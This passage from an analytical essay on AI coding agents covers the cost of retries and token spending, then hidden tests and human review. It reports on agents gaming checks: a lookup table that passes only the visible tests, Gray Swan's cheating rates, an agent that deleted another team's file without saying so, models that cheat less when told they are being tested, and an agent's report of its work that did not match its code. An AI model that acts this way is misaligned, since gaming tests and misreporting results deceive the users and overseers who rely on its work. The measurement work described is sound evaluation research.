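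The third set comes from τ²-bench, in which agents hold conversations to resolve airline and telecom requests. It has 164 tasks and four set-ups, based on Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The cost per completion rose by 24%, compared with 90% for OpenHands. This may be because the conversations varied less in difficulty than the bug reports, but Huang didn't test this. Two of the three sets use the same bug reports, so the sets are not three independent confirmations.

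A failed run may cost more than a successful run at the same task. Huang also checked whether this matters by replacing each run's cost with the average for its task, which changed the overall increases by less than 1%.

### Why replay can't test feedback

Every run in these calculations started from the original prompt and a clean copy of the workspace. No agent saw what had gone wrong in another run, so Huang could put the runs in any order.

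When an agent retries with feedback, the new attempt depends on how the previous one failed, but the records contain no such retries. An error report might have helped a great deal. If it had raised the success rate of the second attempt from 16% to 30% at the same cost per attempt, each added completion would have cost about $1.61 instead of $3.02. It might also have led the agent to keep repairing a bad design. Measuring the effect of feedback would require records of consecutive attempts, including the feedback the agent received.

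Even for fresh retries, the figures apply only if new attempts behave like the recorded ones, which they may not after a model update. The replay also can't go beyond the number of runs on record, so the OpenHands data don't show what a fifth attempt would have added.

### Where the tokens went

Bai and colleagues ran eight models four times on each of the 500 tasks, for a total of 16,000 runs. An average run used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code and 3,500 times as many as a coding problem that a model answers in one step without tools. These ratios don't show how much more an agent would use on the same question, because the agent had the very different job of finding and fixing a fault in a whole project.

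Most of the difference came from input tokens, because an agent rereads its whole history after every tool call. Smith (2026), in *How are AI agents spending your tokens?*, compares the growing context to a snowball. The total rises roughly with the square of the number of rounds, although Bai and colleagues call the growth exponential.

They also sorted the rounds of Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs by purpose. About 30% of the rounds were for exploring the project, 34% for editing and debugging, and only 17% for testing and other checks.

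### An unpredictable bill

The task that used the most tokens averaged about 7 million more than the task that used the fewest. Token use also varied when the same model repeated the same task. The longest of four runs typically used about twice as many tokens as the shortest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many as another.

Experts' estimates of how long a task would take a person were a poor guide to how many tokens agents would use on it. Agents did tend to use more tokens on tasks with longer estimates, but on about 7% of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes, they used more than the average for tasks rated at over an hour.

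The agents also couldn't predict their token use well. Bai and colleagues let them inspect the project and make an estimate before starting. The correlation between predicted and actual use never exceeded 0.39, and all the models tended to guess too low. For two older Claude models, making the prediction cost more than twice as much as doing the task. Jiaxin Pei, one of the researchers, told Smith that this unpredictability is the main obstacle to charging customers for results, because a provider learns what a task costs only after finishing it.

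Part of the problem is that agents tend to keep working too long on tasks they end up failing. All eight models solved 230 of the tasks and none solved another 100, and they generally used more tokens on the tasks they failed. The difference was under half a million tokens per task for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, but about 2 million for Kimi K2. A token limit therefore saves more money with some models than with others.

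### Costlier runs were not more accurate

To see whether extra spending helped, Bai and colleagues ranked each model's four runs at a task by cost. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest, then leveled off. Comparing runs at the same task keeps differences in difficulty from skewing the result, since hard tasks both cost more and fail more often.

But it doesn't show that a larger budget is useless. The agents decided when to stop, and an agent that starts with a wrong idea is likely to take longer and more likely to fail. Suppose half of all runs find the fault quickly, finish after 1 million tokens and succeed 80% of the time. The other half start badly, finish after 2 million and succeed 60% of the time. The longer runs succeed less often, yet a limit of 1 million tokens would reduce overall success from 70% to 40%, because none of the slow runs would finish.

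Experiments that change the token limit avoid this problem. In McFadyen and colleagues' study, a higher limit helped considerably on FrontierMath but did almost nothing on SWE-bench Pro, so more tokens may indeed do little for agents that fix bugs.

In the most expensive runs, agents much more often reopened and edited files they had already worked on, which may be a warning sign. Stopping such a run and starting afresh might save money, but the pattern alone doesn't establish that. Testing it would require restarting a random half of the runs that show the sign and letting the others continue.

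### Ord's hourly cost

Even if retries are cheap on short bug reports, agents might become uneconomical on longer tasks. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord asked whether the growing time horizons METR had measured reflected better agents or just higher spending. He wanted to know how much an agent costs per hour of human work it replaces.

METR couldn't answer this from its total spending, because it deliberately lets agents run well past the point where their results stop improving. Ord instead used a chart that METR had published with its evaluation of GPT-5. METR had given each model a generous budget and then worked out what horizon it would have had with a smaller one, counting every run that had not yet finished as a failure. If $H(B)$ is the 50% horizon with a limit of $B$ dollars per task, Ord's hourly cost is

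$$\frac{B}{H(B)}.$$

Ord marked two points on each model's curve. At the "sweet spot", this ratio is at its lowest. At the "saturation point", spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%, a threshold he admits is somewhat arbitrary.

Ord read from the chart that GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour at a horizon of 45 minutes and $120 an hour at two hours, which correspond to limits of about $10 and $240 per task. Making the horizon less than three times as long thus required a limit about 25 times as high. The $120 hourly cost equals what the chart implies for a human engineer, but the agent fails half of the tasks at that length. o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half.

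Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs at both points. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and he expected practical use to fall further behind METR's trend.

Ord also cautioned that the chart covered few models and that some curves jumped at the end because the agents waited until the last moment to answer. METR had estimated the costs of OpenAI's newer models from o1's prices, and Ord thought the true costs might be several times lower. This matters a great deal for the trend because o3 and GPT-5 had both long horizons and high estimated costs.

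### What successful runs cost

A critic of Ord's analysis used METR's records of individual runs to calculate the ratio of each successful run's token cost to the human cost of the same task. The calculation covered tasks between about 0.8 and 1.3 times as long as each model's 50% horizon. The median ratio for leading models was around 3%, and it had not risen as horizons grew from minutes to hours.

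GPT-5's successful runs on tasks that take a person one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29. An engineer paid $120 an hour would cost $120 to $240 per task. Yet GPT-5 needs a spending limit of more than $10 to reach a time horizon of one to two hours by Ord's method.

The gap arises because the limit applies to each task, while the horizon comes from a curve fitted to all the tasks. When GPT-5's limit rises above $10, most of the improvement comes from tasks that take people 4 to 16 hours. A few expensive successes on those tasks shift the whole curve, including the point where it crosses 50%, so the estimated horizon can grow even if the agent does no better on two-hour tasks.

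If the agent spends $10 on a four-hour task, it costs $2.50 an hour. But if a $10 limit gives a horizon of 1.6 hours, Ord's ratio is $6.25 an hour, because it divides the cost of the four-hour task by the length of a shorter one. Most tasks near the horizon also cost far less than the limit. The critic estimated that the method overstated the median hourly cost of successful runs by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model. Because the error varies so much between models, it could also distort the trend.

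Prices also explain part of the disagreement about GPT-5. The critic applied a version of Ord's method to newer data and prices and got results from $5 to $59 an hour across the models, well below Ord's $120 for GPT-5.

The critic's costs are estimates too. METR's data give only the total number of tokens for most runs, so the critic assumed that half were input and half were output. This assumption may overstate costs if the totals include text that the agent read repeatedly, because agents mostly read cached input, which is much cheaper. The critic found the estimates reasonable after comparing them with the exact costs of a few tasks.

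### Counting the failures

Counting only successes also makes agents look cheap because the average leaves out tasks they never complete. An agent may easily finish one task that takes a person two hours and never manage another of the same length. METR's results for GPT-5 were split in this way, so the cost of its successes is a poor guide to what it would take to complete the tasks it always failed.

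The critic acknowledged this effect, which probably also explains why the longest successful tasks had the lowest costs relative to human wages. To check this, the critic looked at each model's 80% horizon, where the agent completes most tasks, so there is less room for selection. Costs there were still well below human wages, although o1 and an early version of it were noticeably more expensive.

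Including failed runs raised the median cost for these two models and for o3, all of which had costly failed runs. The median changed little for most other models, and there was still no upward trend.

However, the cost per completion has to include the failed runs, so it differs from the median cost of all runs. Suppose GPT-5 attempts 100 tasks that each take a person an hour and a half, and completes half of them at an average of $1.29. If the failures cost the same, each completion costs $2.58. If every failure uses up a $10 limit, each completion costs $11.29. The engineer would cost $180 per task, so the agent is much cheaper either way, provided that the successful half can be identified for free.

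The critic's most useful calculation counts a run only if the agent succeeds and spends no more than a fixed share of what a human would cost. If that share is 1/32 and an engineer earns $120 an hour, the limit for a two-hour task is $7.50. Within such limits, the longest tasks that agents could complete half the time still doubled in length about every three months, almost as fast as with no limit.

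This addresses Ord's worry about affordability more directly than the cost of successful runs does. However, it relies on fitted curves, and the strictest limits excluded some models. METR also ran different models in different agent programs, so the models' costs are harder to compare, though the differences would have to be very large to hide a strong trend.

### Larger tasks or more spending per hour of work

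Agents can cost more to run without becoming less competitive with human workers, since they may be taking on larger tasks. Suppose one model costs $2 to run on a task that would take a person an hour. If its successor costs $8 on a four-hour task, the cost per hour of human work is unchanged. If the successor costs $8 on another one-hour task, its cost has moved closer to that of hiring someone.

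Greenblatt, who drew this distinction for Redwood Research, expects an agent's costs to grow roughly in proportion to task length at first, as a person's do. Beyond some length, the agent needs more and more computing for each further gain. A better model extends the range in which costs stay proportional. He suspected that most progress in 2025 came from extending this range, with exceptions such as the systems that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. His charts used invented numbers to illustrate the idea, so the critic's analysis of METR's runs is better evidence that it describes real agents.

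In ordinary work, cost may stay proportional to task length over a shorter range than it does on METR's tasks. Those tasks come with clear instructions, while an engineer often has to find out what a customer or colleague wants. An agent without this knowledge may try many wrong approaches, and its costs could then grow faster than the length of the task.

Cunningham (2026), in *Expenditure on Agents*, describes a similar pattern from METR, in which an agent usually either does a task more cheaply than a person or can't do it at all. If this is right, spending as much as an engineer would cost won't let an agent do most of the tasks it now fails.

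It also means that spending on agents is a poor measure of their value. If a company spends $E$ to produce value $V$, it should keep spending until another dollar produces only a dollar of value. At that point,

$$\frac{E}{V}=\frac{dV}{dE}\cdot\frac{E}{V},$$

and the right-hand side is the elasticity, the percentage gain in value from spending 1% more. If 10% more spending produces only 1% more value, the best budget is a tenth of the value produced. A small bill can therefore go with a large benefit.

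### When people become the better buy

An open-ended task, such as making a program faster, has no fixed point at which it counts as solved. METR (2026) compared agents and people on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Its measure, the expenditure horizon, is the budget at which agents and people would achieve the same improvement. Agents achieve more on smaller budgets, and people achieve more on larger ones.

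The estimate of human cost came mainly from interviews with two frequent contributors, which suggested that each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500. METR made six long agent runs, spending more than $10,000, and estimated expenditure horizons between zero and $3,000. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but the apparent gains by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR retested their programs.

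Ord's concern looks more justified here, because additional spending on an agent eventually achieves less than the same money spent on people. But METR thinks its set-up was wasteful. Computing for experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so a comparison based only on tokens would have left out most of the cost. The human estimate is also very rough.

### Which question each measure answers

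METR (2026) distinguishes measures that compare results at a fixed level of spending from those that compare the spending needed for a fixed result. The critic's figure is close to the second kind, because it compares the cost of a result the agent achieved with what a person would cost for the same result. This comparison suits a company deciding whether to give agents the tasks they can already do.

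Ord's figure is the limit each task needs for a model to reach its full measured horizon. It is useful to anyone who must authorize that limit or wants to know how much a reported horizon depends on generous budgets. It overstates what an average run costs, because most runs stop well below the limit.

An operator who wants to know the price of making an agent complete a task it currently fails needs the marginal cost, which neither measure gives. Huang calculated it for short bug reports, but METR's successful runs alone are not enough to calculate it.

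### Prices fall after a model's release

*How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI's reply to Ord, points out that all the models in his chart were among the best available when they came out. The chart therefore can't show how much cheaper the same ability becomes later. The cost falls because developers can train smaller models to imitate larger ones, models learn to solve a problem with fewer tokens, and new chips do more computing per dollar.

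In an example from Epoch, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to reach about 27% accuracy on FrontierMath in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 could reach the same accuracy with 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell by a factor of about three, equivalent to a factor of five over a full year. Epoch estimates very roughly that such costs generally fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

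Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, reached a similar range by combining benchmark results with old price lists from April 2024 to November 2025. They estimated how quickly the price of a given score fell among models that offered the best performance for their price:

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price for a given score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 |
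| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32.2 |

A value below 1 would mean that the price rose. The software estimate, the only one of the three that measures agents working on software projects, rests on only 13 data points and is compatible with no fall in price. The evidence for rapidly falling prices is therefore much stronger for answering questions than for the long agent runs that worried Ord.

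Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. This can happen even while the cost of matching last year's performance falls. If a token becomes ten times cheaper to compute but a better score takes a hundred times as many tokens, the record score costs ten times as much as before.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6 times, so each unit of computing could support about 1.8 times as much agent work. These figures measure supply, and customers see lower prices only if providers pass the savings on.

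Epoch warns that the price trend may slow. Very small models may never become good general agents, and models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be less reliable outside benchmarks.

Ord allowed for a delay while prices fell. At Epoch's rates, if a new ability costs ten times what a buyer will pay, the wait is 12 to 17 months. Later models will have the same wait if their hourly cost at release doesn't change. If that cost triples each year while prices fall fivefold a year, the wait grows by about eight months a year. Falling prices alone therefore don't refute Ord's prediction of a growing delay. METR's individual runs are stronger evidence against it because they show no rise in cost relative to human wages, although METR's current tasks can't reliably test this for agents with horizons above 16 hours.

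## Hidden tests and human reviewers: what a pass leaves out

For the costs per completion in the last section, a task counted as complete once the agent's work passed the benchmark's tests. If a third of those passes are wrong, a completion that seems to cost 70 cents really costs $1.05. To find out how many are wrong, researchers need a second check that the agent did not use while working. They have mostly used extra tests or asked experienced programmers to read the code.

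### Stricter tests for code that has already passed

Stroebl and colleagues used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python problems that also have extended versions with many more tests. Each model wrote at least 200 solutions to every HumanEval problem and 50 to every MBPP problem. The original tests acted as the checker. The researchers ran the extended tests on the solutions that passed, and counted each one that failed as a false pass.

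Weaker models produced more false passes. Across models from OpenAI, Meta and Cohere, the share of accepted solutions that were correct rose almost linearly with the model's single-attempt accuracy. Many of the weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests, so strengthening the worst test suites might remove many of the false passes.

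The researchers also read ten false passes. One problem was to pick out the positive numbers in a list. The model's solution also turned decimals into whole numbers, which the original tests missed because they contained no decimals. Another solution couldn't handle an empty list, and another was too slow on large inputs. Some failures are debatable. One problem doesn't specify what should happen with an empty list, but the extended tests reject programs that report an error instead of returning an empty list.

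To see how many attempts were worthwhile, Stroebl and colleagues gave one point for a correct solution, took away between zero and eight points for a false pass, and treated computing as free. With a penalty of four points, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they compared. With a high enough penalty, not trying at all was best. Across the experiments, the best limit was often below ten. False passes built up much more slowly for the Code Llama and Cohere models, so more attempts were worthwhile when the penalty was low. The researchers found no intuitive reason for this difference.

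These models all date from 2024 or earlier, each task was a single function, and every attempt started from scratch. Agents now write whole programs and can see which tests they fail, so newer experiments are a better guide to how they perform.

### Visible and hidden tests for large programs

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programs to write. The reference versions ranged from about 1,500 lines of code, for a reader for the JSON data format, to about 110,000, for an operating system kernel. The agents included Codex running GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, and the open-source tool OpenCode running several other models.

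Each agent could run a set of visible tests and revise its program. These tests check one feature at a time, while the hidden tests combine features. In the database task, for example, separate visible tests cover joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, and a hidden test may do all three in one query. The written specification requires such combinations, and the reference program passes both sets of tests. Zhao and colleagues measured the difference between the two pass rates:

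$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}.$$

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but many of their programs failed a large share of the hidden ones. Claude Code's average gap between visible and hidden scores was 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how the outer loop chose which version to develop further. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but even the strongest had one. Since all the models had almost the same visible score, a developer who saw only that score could not have told the good programs from the bad ones.

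Larger programs tended to have larger gaps. Zhao and colleagues found that the 90th percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. No gap exceeded 21 points on programs under 10,000 lines. On programs over 25,000 lines, the largest gap was 100 points, meaning the agent's program passed every visible test and no hidden one. But program length explained only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

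Zhao and colleagues attribute the trend to the growing number of ways in which features can interact. Ten features form 45 pairs, but 50 form 1,225. The benchmark's design may also contribute, because the long programs have about nine times as many lines as the short ones but almost the same number of visible tests (54 on average, compared with 53). That is roughly one visible test per thousand lines for a long program and ten for a short one. If sparser testing explains part of the trend, a team that adds tests as its program grows might see a smaller gap.

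### More searching and more tests

Longer searches didn't reliably close the gap. Zhao and colleagues compared three outer loops. One follows Huntley's approach and keeps revising a single version. Another does the same but remembers the version with the best visible score. The third, AIDE, branches out from the most promising version. With all three, the typical gap stayed above zero throughout the search, and the worst gaps often grew. No loop was best for every agent. Zhao and colleagues work at Weco AI, which develops AIDE, but their results don't particularly favor it.

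The gap between visible and hidden pass rates can grow even as a program improves. Suppose a program passes 80 of 100 visible tests and 80 of 100 hidden ones. The agent then repairs all 20 visible failures, and those repairs also fix 10 of the hidden failures. The program now does better on both sets, but the gap has grown from zero to 10 points. A gap of zero doesn't show that a program works, because a program that fails every test also has no gap.

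One run, on a compiler for the C programming language, did get worse. Codex wrote a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same search, it used an existing compiler to work out the right outputs for the visible tests, stored them in a table, and wrote a 2,900-line program that just looked up each input. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and AIDE chose it over the real compiler because its visible score was higher.

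To narrow the gap, Zhao and colleagues made the visible tests more like the hidden ones, with mixed results. In one database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, but that task has only 11 hidden tests, so the change amounts to about three tests in a single run. On the C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed. More tests help an agent only if it is able to build what the earlier tests left out.

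### Cheating or unfinished work?

Zhao and colleagues call their measure the "reward hacking gap". The name suits the lookup table, but it's misleading for most of the programs they inspected, because deliberate exploits were rare. Far more often, an agent had written each feature separately, and the features didn't work together. In one database, the code for grouping rows couldn't find columns that came from a second table. That program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues describe the failure as not deliberate.

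Ordinary mistakes also produce a gap, even when nobody cheats. If each feature works 95% of the time and errors are independent, a test of one feature passes 95% of the time, but a test that needs four features passes only 81% of the time, a gap of 14 points.

The difficulty is greater in an earlier experiment that Zhao and colleagues include in an appendix. Agents tried to speed up small pieces of code for graphics processors, and the hidden evaluation measured whether a whole model then trained faster. In 73.8% of cases, the piece of code became faster but the training didn't. The researchers counted all of these cases as reward hacking. Some may have been, since an agent can gain speed by switching off something that training needs. But a legitimate speedup to code that accounts for little of the total training time would give the same result.

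Zhao and colleagues also tested the C compiler that Claude wrote in a separate project, one of the demonstrations that impressed Greenblatt. Its developers had tested it on more than 900 C programs from a well-known collection, and it passed them all. On SpecBench it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. It handled valid programs well but accepted many invalid ones, such as a program that passes three values to a function that takes two. The collection contained no tests of this kind, so the fault went unnoticed. The 83.3% also overstates how well the compiler does on tests its developers hadn't used, because 150 of the 299 hidden tests came from the same collection. If the compiler passed all 150, it passed only about two thirds of the rest.

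A wrong result is just as bad for the user whether the agent cheated or overlooked something, but the remedies differ. If a new test exposes the fault, an agent may fix something it overlooked, but an agent that cheats may find a way around that test too.

One way to tell these cases apart is to plant opportunities to cheat. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds shortcuts to command-line tasks, designed so that a program can detect whether an agent has used them. This separates ordinary failures from attempts to use the shortcuts without relying on a person or a model to guess what the agent was doing, but it detects only the planted shortcuts.

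### How often current agents cheat

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, gives the most recent cheating rates for a wide range of models. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, lists results from across the range:

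| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences in the table mean little, but the difference between the top and bottom is far too large to be chance. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, but according to Faisal it pays for the public ones itself.

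Gray Swan counts tampering with a scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary, so these are not rates of false passes. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report doing so, which a test of free disk space would not have caught.

Even a low rate of cheating matters when an agent keeps trying. If an agent honestly solves a hard task in 4% of attempts and cheats its way past the checker in another 4%, half of the accepted results are cheats, even when the checker rejects every honest mistake.

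Cheating rates also depend heavily on the situation. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports rates of about 10% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 30% for Claude Opus 5.5 on a benchmark still under development, while Gray Swan gives 4.1% for both. In a task where models often took a forbidden shortcut, peralice also added one line telling the agent that it was in a benchmark of agent behavior. This cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but the previous version's only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the effect is real, a model that recognizes a test without being told may cheat more in real use than it does in testing.

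Instructions and examples also have a large effect on how often agents cheat. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. After seeing an AI reviewer reject a cheat, 34% still cheated.

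If an early attempt contains a cheat, an agent that reads the record of that attempt may learn how to do it, even if the cheat is marked as having failed. This is a problem for feedback retries but not for fresh ones. Vaid studied agents that saw their teammates' work, so it's less certain that an agent reading its own old attempts would behave the same way.

### What project maintainers rejected

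Tests can show whether a program works on certain inputs, but developers also need to be able to understand and maintain its code. The four maintainers in METR's study reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) that AI agents had written for three open-source Python projects. Of these, 265 had passed SWE-bench Verified's hidden tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers also reviewed human-written patches and accepted 68% of them. They didn't know whether a person or an agent had written each patch.

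METR counted patches that failed the tests as rejected, then divided the agents' acceptance rate by the 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the agents' score based on maintainers' decisions was still about 24 percentage points below their automatic score. Without it, the difference was about 35 points.

Even after the adjustment, reviewers would not have accepted roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. If the same share applied to the GPT-5 runs in the last section, the cost would rise from 70 cents per completion to about $1.40 per acceptable patch, excluding the cost of review.

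The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good patches by agents as often as good patches by people. The maintainers may have recognized some of the human patches, since their projects had already adopted them. That would make the 68% too high and the agents' adjusted scores too low. On the other hand, METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which helped the agents because they often fail to write tests.

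The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches that had passed:

- The code was poor, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions.
- The patch broke something else in the project.
- The patch didn't properly fix the reported problem.

Only the last two are clearly false passes, meaning the code behaves wrongly. The mix of problems varied by model. Compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 had more patches whose only problem was code quality and fewer that failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Claude models.

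Taste doesn't explain the whole difference. When METR instead counted every patch that the maintainers considered at least 80% of the way to acceptable, a standard most of the human patches met, the agents still scored about half as high as they did under automatic grading.

METR stresses that the agents had a single attempt and never saw the reviewers' comments. Human developers usually revise their work after a review, so the results apply to first drafts and don't show that agents are unable to write acceptable code. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is more than a year old. The maintainers' scores seemed to be rising more slowly than the automatic ones, but the evidence was weak and largely disappeared when METR looked only at models that had been the best when they came out.

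An earlier METR study gives a rough idea of how much revision such drafts need. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the hidden tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its patches, and none was ready to use. Four of the 15 had passed the hidden tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and one had errors in its core functionality. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a patch that had passed, while the original developers had taken 1.3 hours per task. So a draft that isn't ready can still save time, although four patches are too few to show how much.

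### Maintainers' standards for newer models

Having maintainers read every patch is slow. For *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) instead had more than 20 maintainers write down their standards in advance, spending over 40 hours on each of 150 tasks. A patch that misses any essential standard scores zero. If it meets all the essential ones, its score also reflects smaller matters such as style.

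Programs and models can then apply the standards to any number of patches. Ordinary tests check behavior. The system checks the quality of the agent's own tests by running them on the old code, where they should fail. Other rules limit which files a patch may change, and a model judges readability.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score, 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. In one task, the agent had to create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a project. Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning and the old method for the remaining lines. The output was exactly right, so no test of the current behavior could reveal the inconsistency. But if a developer later changed where warnings go, only the first line would go to the new place.

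The team works at Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin and so has a commercial interest in how people measure coding agents. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, Cognition's public leaderboard has since moved to a new version of the benchmark. The June scores are weak evidence about today's best models, but they show that problems like those METR found persisted in models newer than the ones METR tested.

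### Correct work that tests reject

OpenAI estimated in its audit of SWE-bench Pro that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. Many of them cause false rejections. Some tests require details that the task description doesn't mention, as in the pyreverse task. Some descriptions omit a requirement that nobody could reasonably guess, and others point the agent toward behavior that the tests reject. The remaining faults lead to false passes, because the tests cover too little of the requested feature.

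These faults come from how people build such benchmarks. A developer who fixes a bug writes tests for that fix, often after a long discussion with colleagues. The benchmark uses those tests to grade other solutions, although the developer never meant them to cover every reasonable way of fixing the bug.

The best models' pass rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must pass at least a third of the broken ones, even if it solves all the others. It may pass weak tests with incomplete work, guess the missing details, or remember the original code. A high score on a flawed benchmark can therefore include both false passes and false rejections, which don't cancel out predictably.

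False rejections can also make retrying useless. Stroebl and colleagues considered them a minor problem. They noted that an agent can't get past a checker that rejects every correct solution, but weren't sure this ever happens in practice. The pyreverse task comes close, because its hidden tests require a function name that hardly any solution will happen to use. If the agent can see the error message, though, it learns the name and loses only one attempt.

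Estimates of how common false rejections are vary widely. METR's maintainers reviewed the 31 patches, covering 27 issues, that had failed SWE-bench Verified's tests. They found only one issue (3.7%) where the tests had rejected an acceptable patch, compared with the 24% that Datacurve's model judge reported for SWE-bench Pro. The benchmarks are different, and with only 27 issues the true rate in METR's study could be as high as 19%. METR also used a stricter definition of false rejection, which excluded patches that worked but were badly written, because the maintainers would reject those too.

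Looser tests reduce false rejections but let more wrong work through. Lu and colleagues try to avoid this trade-off by having a model adapt the tests to each solution before running them, for instance by changing a function name. They report 81% fewer errors than other leading benchmarks, although in one place this figure covers only false passes and in another it covers false rejections too.

### What each kind of check detects

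The studies suggest that hidden tests and human reviewers have different strengths:

| Problem | Hidden tests | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| The program has memorized the visible tests | Detect it with new inputs | Detect it if they read the code |
| Features fail when combined | Detect it if a test combines them | May miss it without running the program |
| The program mishandles a case that no test covers | Miss it | May notice it |
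| The code is hard to maintain | Miss it | Detect it, but disagree about standards |
| The agent copied a published solution | Miss it | Miss it unless they read the record of the run |
| The solution is correct but unusual | May reject it | Can recognize that it works |

Copying is hard to detect because the copied code is correct. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this "solution contamination". It searches the records of agents' runs for copying, and people confirm each case. In its earlier study, METR found that several agents had looked up the human developer's fix online, and it excluded those runs. A company that just wants a bug fixed may not mind, but a copied fix doesn't show how the agent would do on a bug nobody has fixed yet.

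Reviewers also have to look at the work itself, since an agent's description of it may be wrong. When a grader accused Fable 5.2 of cheating, peralice at first suspected the grader, because the agent's explanations were convincing. But the code used different numbers from the ones the agent had reported.

None of these studies shows how many functional errors reviewers would catch without tests. METR told its maintainers that the patches had passed an automatic check, because the maintainers couldn't run the usual tests themselves. To compare reviewers and tests fairly, somebody would have to plant known errors in a set of patches and count how many each method found.

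Hidden tests are easy to rerun, but they become less useful if an operator uses them to decide when to retry, because they then act as the loop's checker and they too pass some wrong results. To measure how often the loop's final results are wrong, the operator then needs another set of tests, or a reviewer, that played no part in choosing those results.

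## Reports from real use: large rewrites, proofs and token bills

People who depend on a program notice faults that its tests missed, which is a check that benchmarks lack. In 2026, three engineers published accounts of large programs that agents had written with strong automatic checkers. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an experiment at Anthropic. Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* and Toub's *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* describe moving existing products to the programming language Rust.

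| | C compiler | Bun | GitHub Copilot runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A description of the compiler | 535,000 lines of Zig code | A program in TypeScript |
| Result | 100,000 lines of Rust | About 780,000 lines of Rust | Over 800,000 lines of Rust |
| Main checkers | Compiler tests, builds of real programs, comparison with another compiler | Bun's own tests, the Rust compiler, AI reviewers | Automated tests, human reviewers |
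| People | One researcher, who mostly built the tests | One engineer, who monitored the agents and corrected their instructions | One lead engineer and several teammates |
| Time | Two weeks | 11 days | 14.5 weeks |
| Cost of tokens | Just under $20,000 | About $165,000 | About $120,000 |

### A C compiler written from scratch

Carlini set 16 agents to work in parallel on a compiler, which turns source code into a program that a computer can run. The agents all used Claude Opus 4.6 and had no internet access. Each ran in a loop like Huntley's, which started a new session whenever the last one ended. An agent claimed a task by writing a file to a shared folder, did the work, merged its changes with the other agents' and moved on. The project took nearly 2,000 sessions, at about $10 each.

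Carlini put most of his effort into the agents' environment, especially the tests, because an agent with a poor checker solves the wrong problem. He collected compiler test suites, wrote scripts that built well-known open-source programs, and added tests when he noticed new kinds of mistakes. He also kept the test output short and added a fast mode that ran only 1% or 10% of the tests, since the agents would otherwise spend hours testing.

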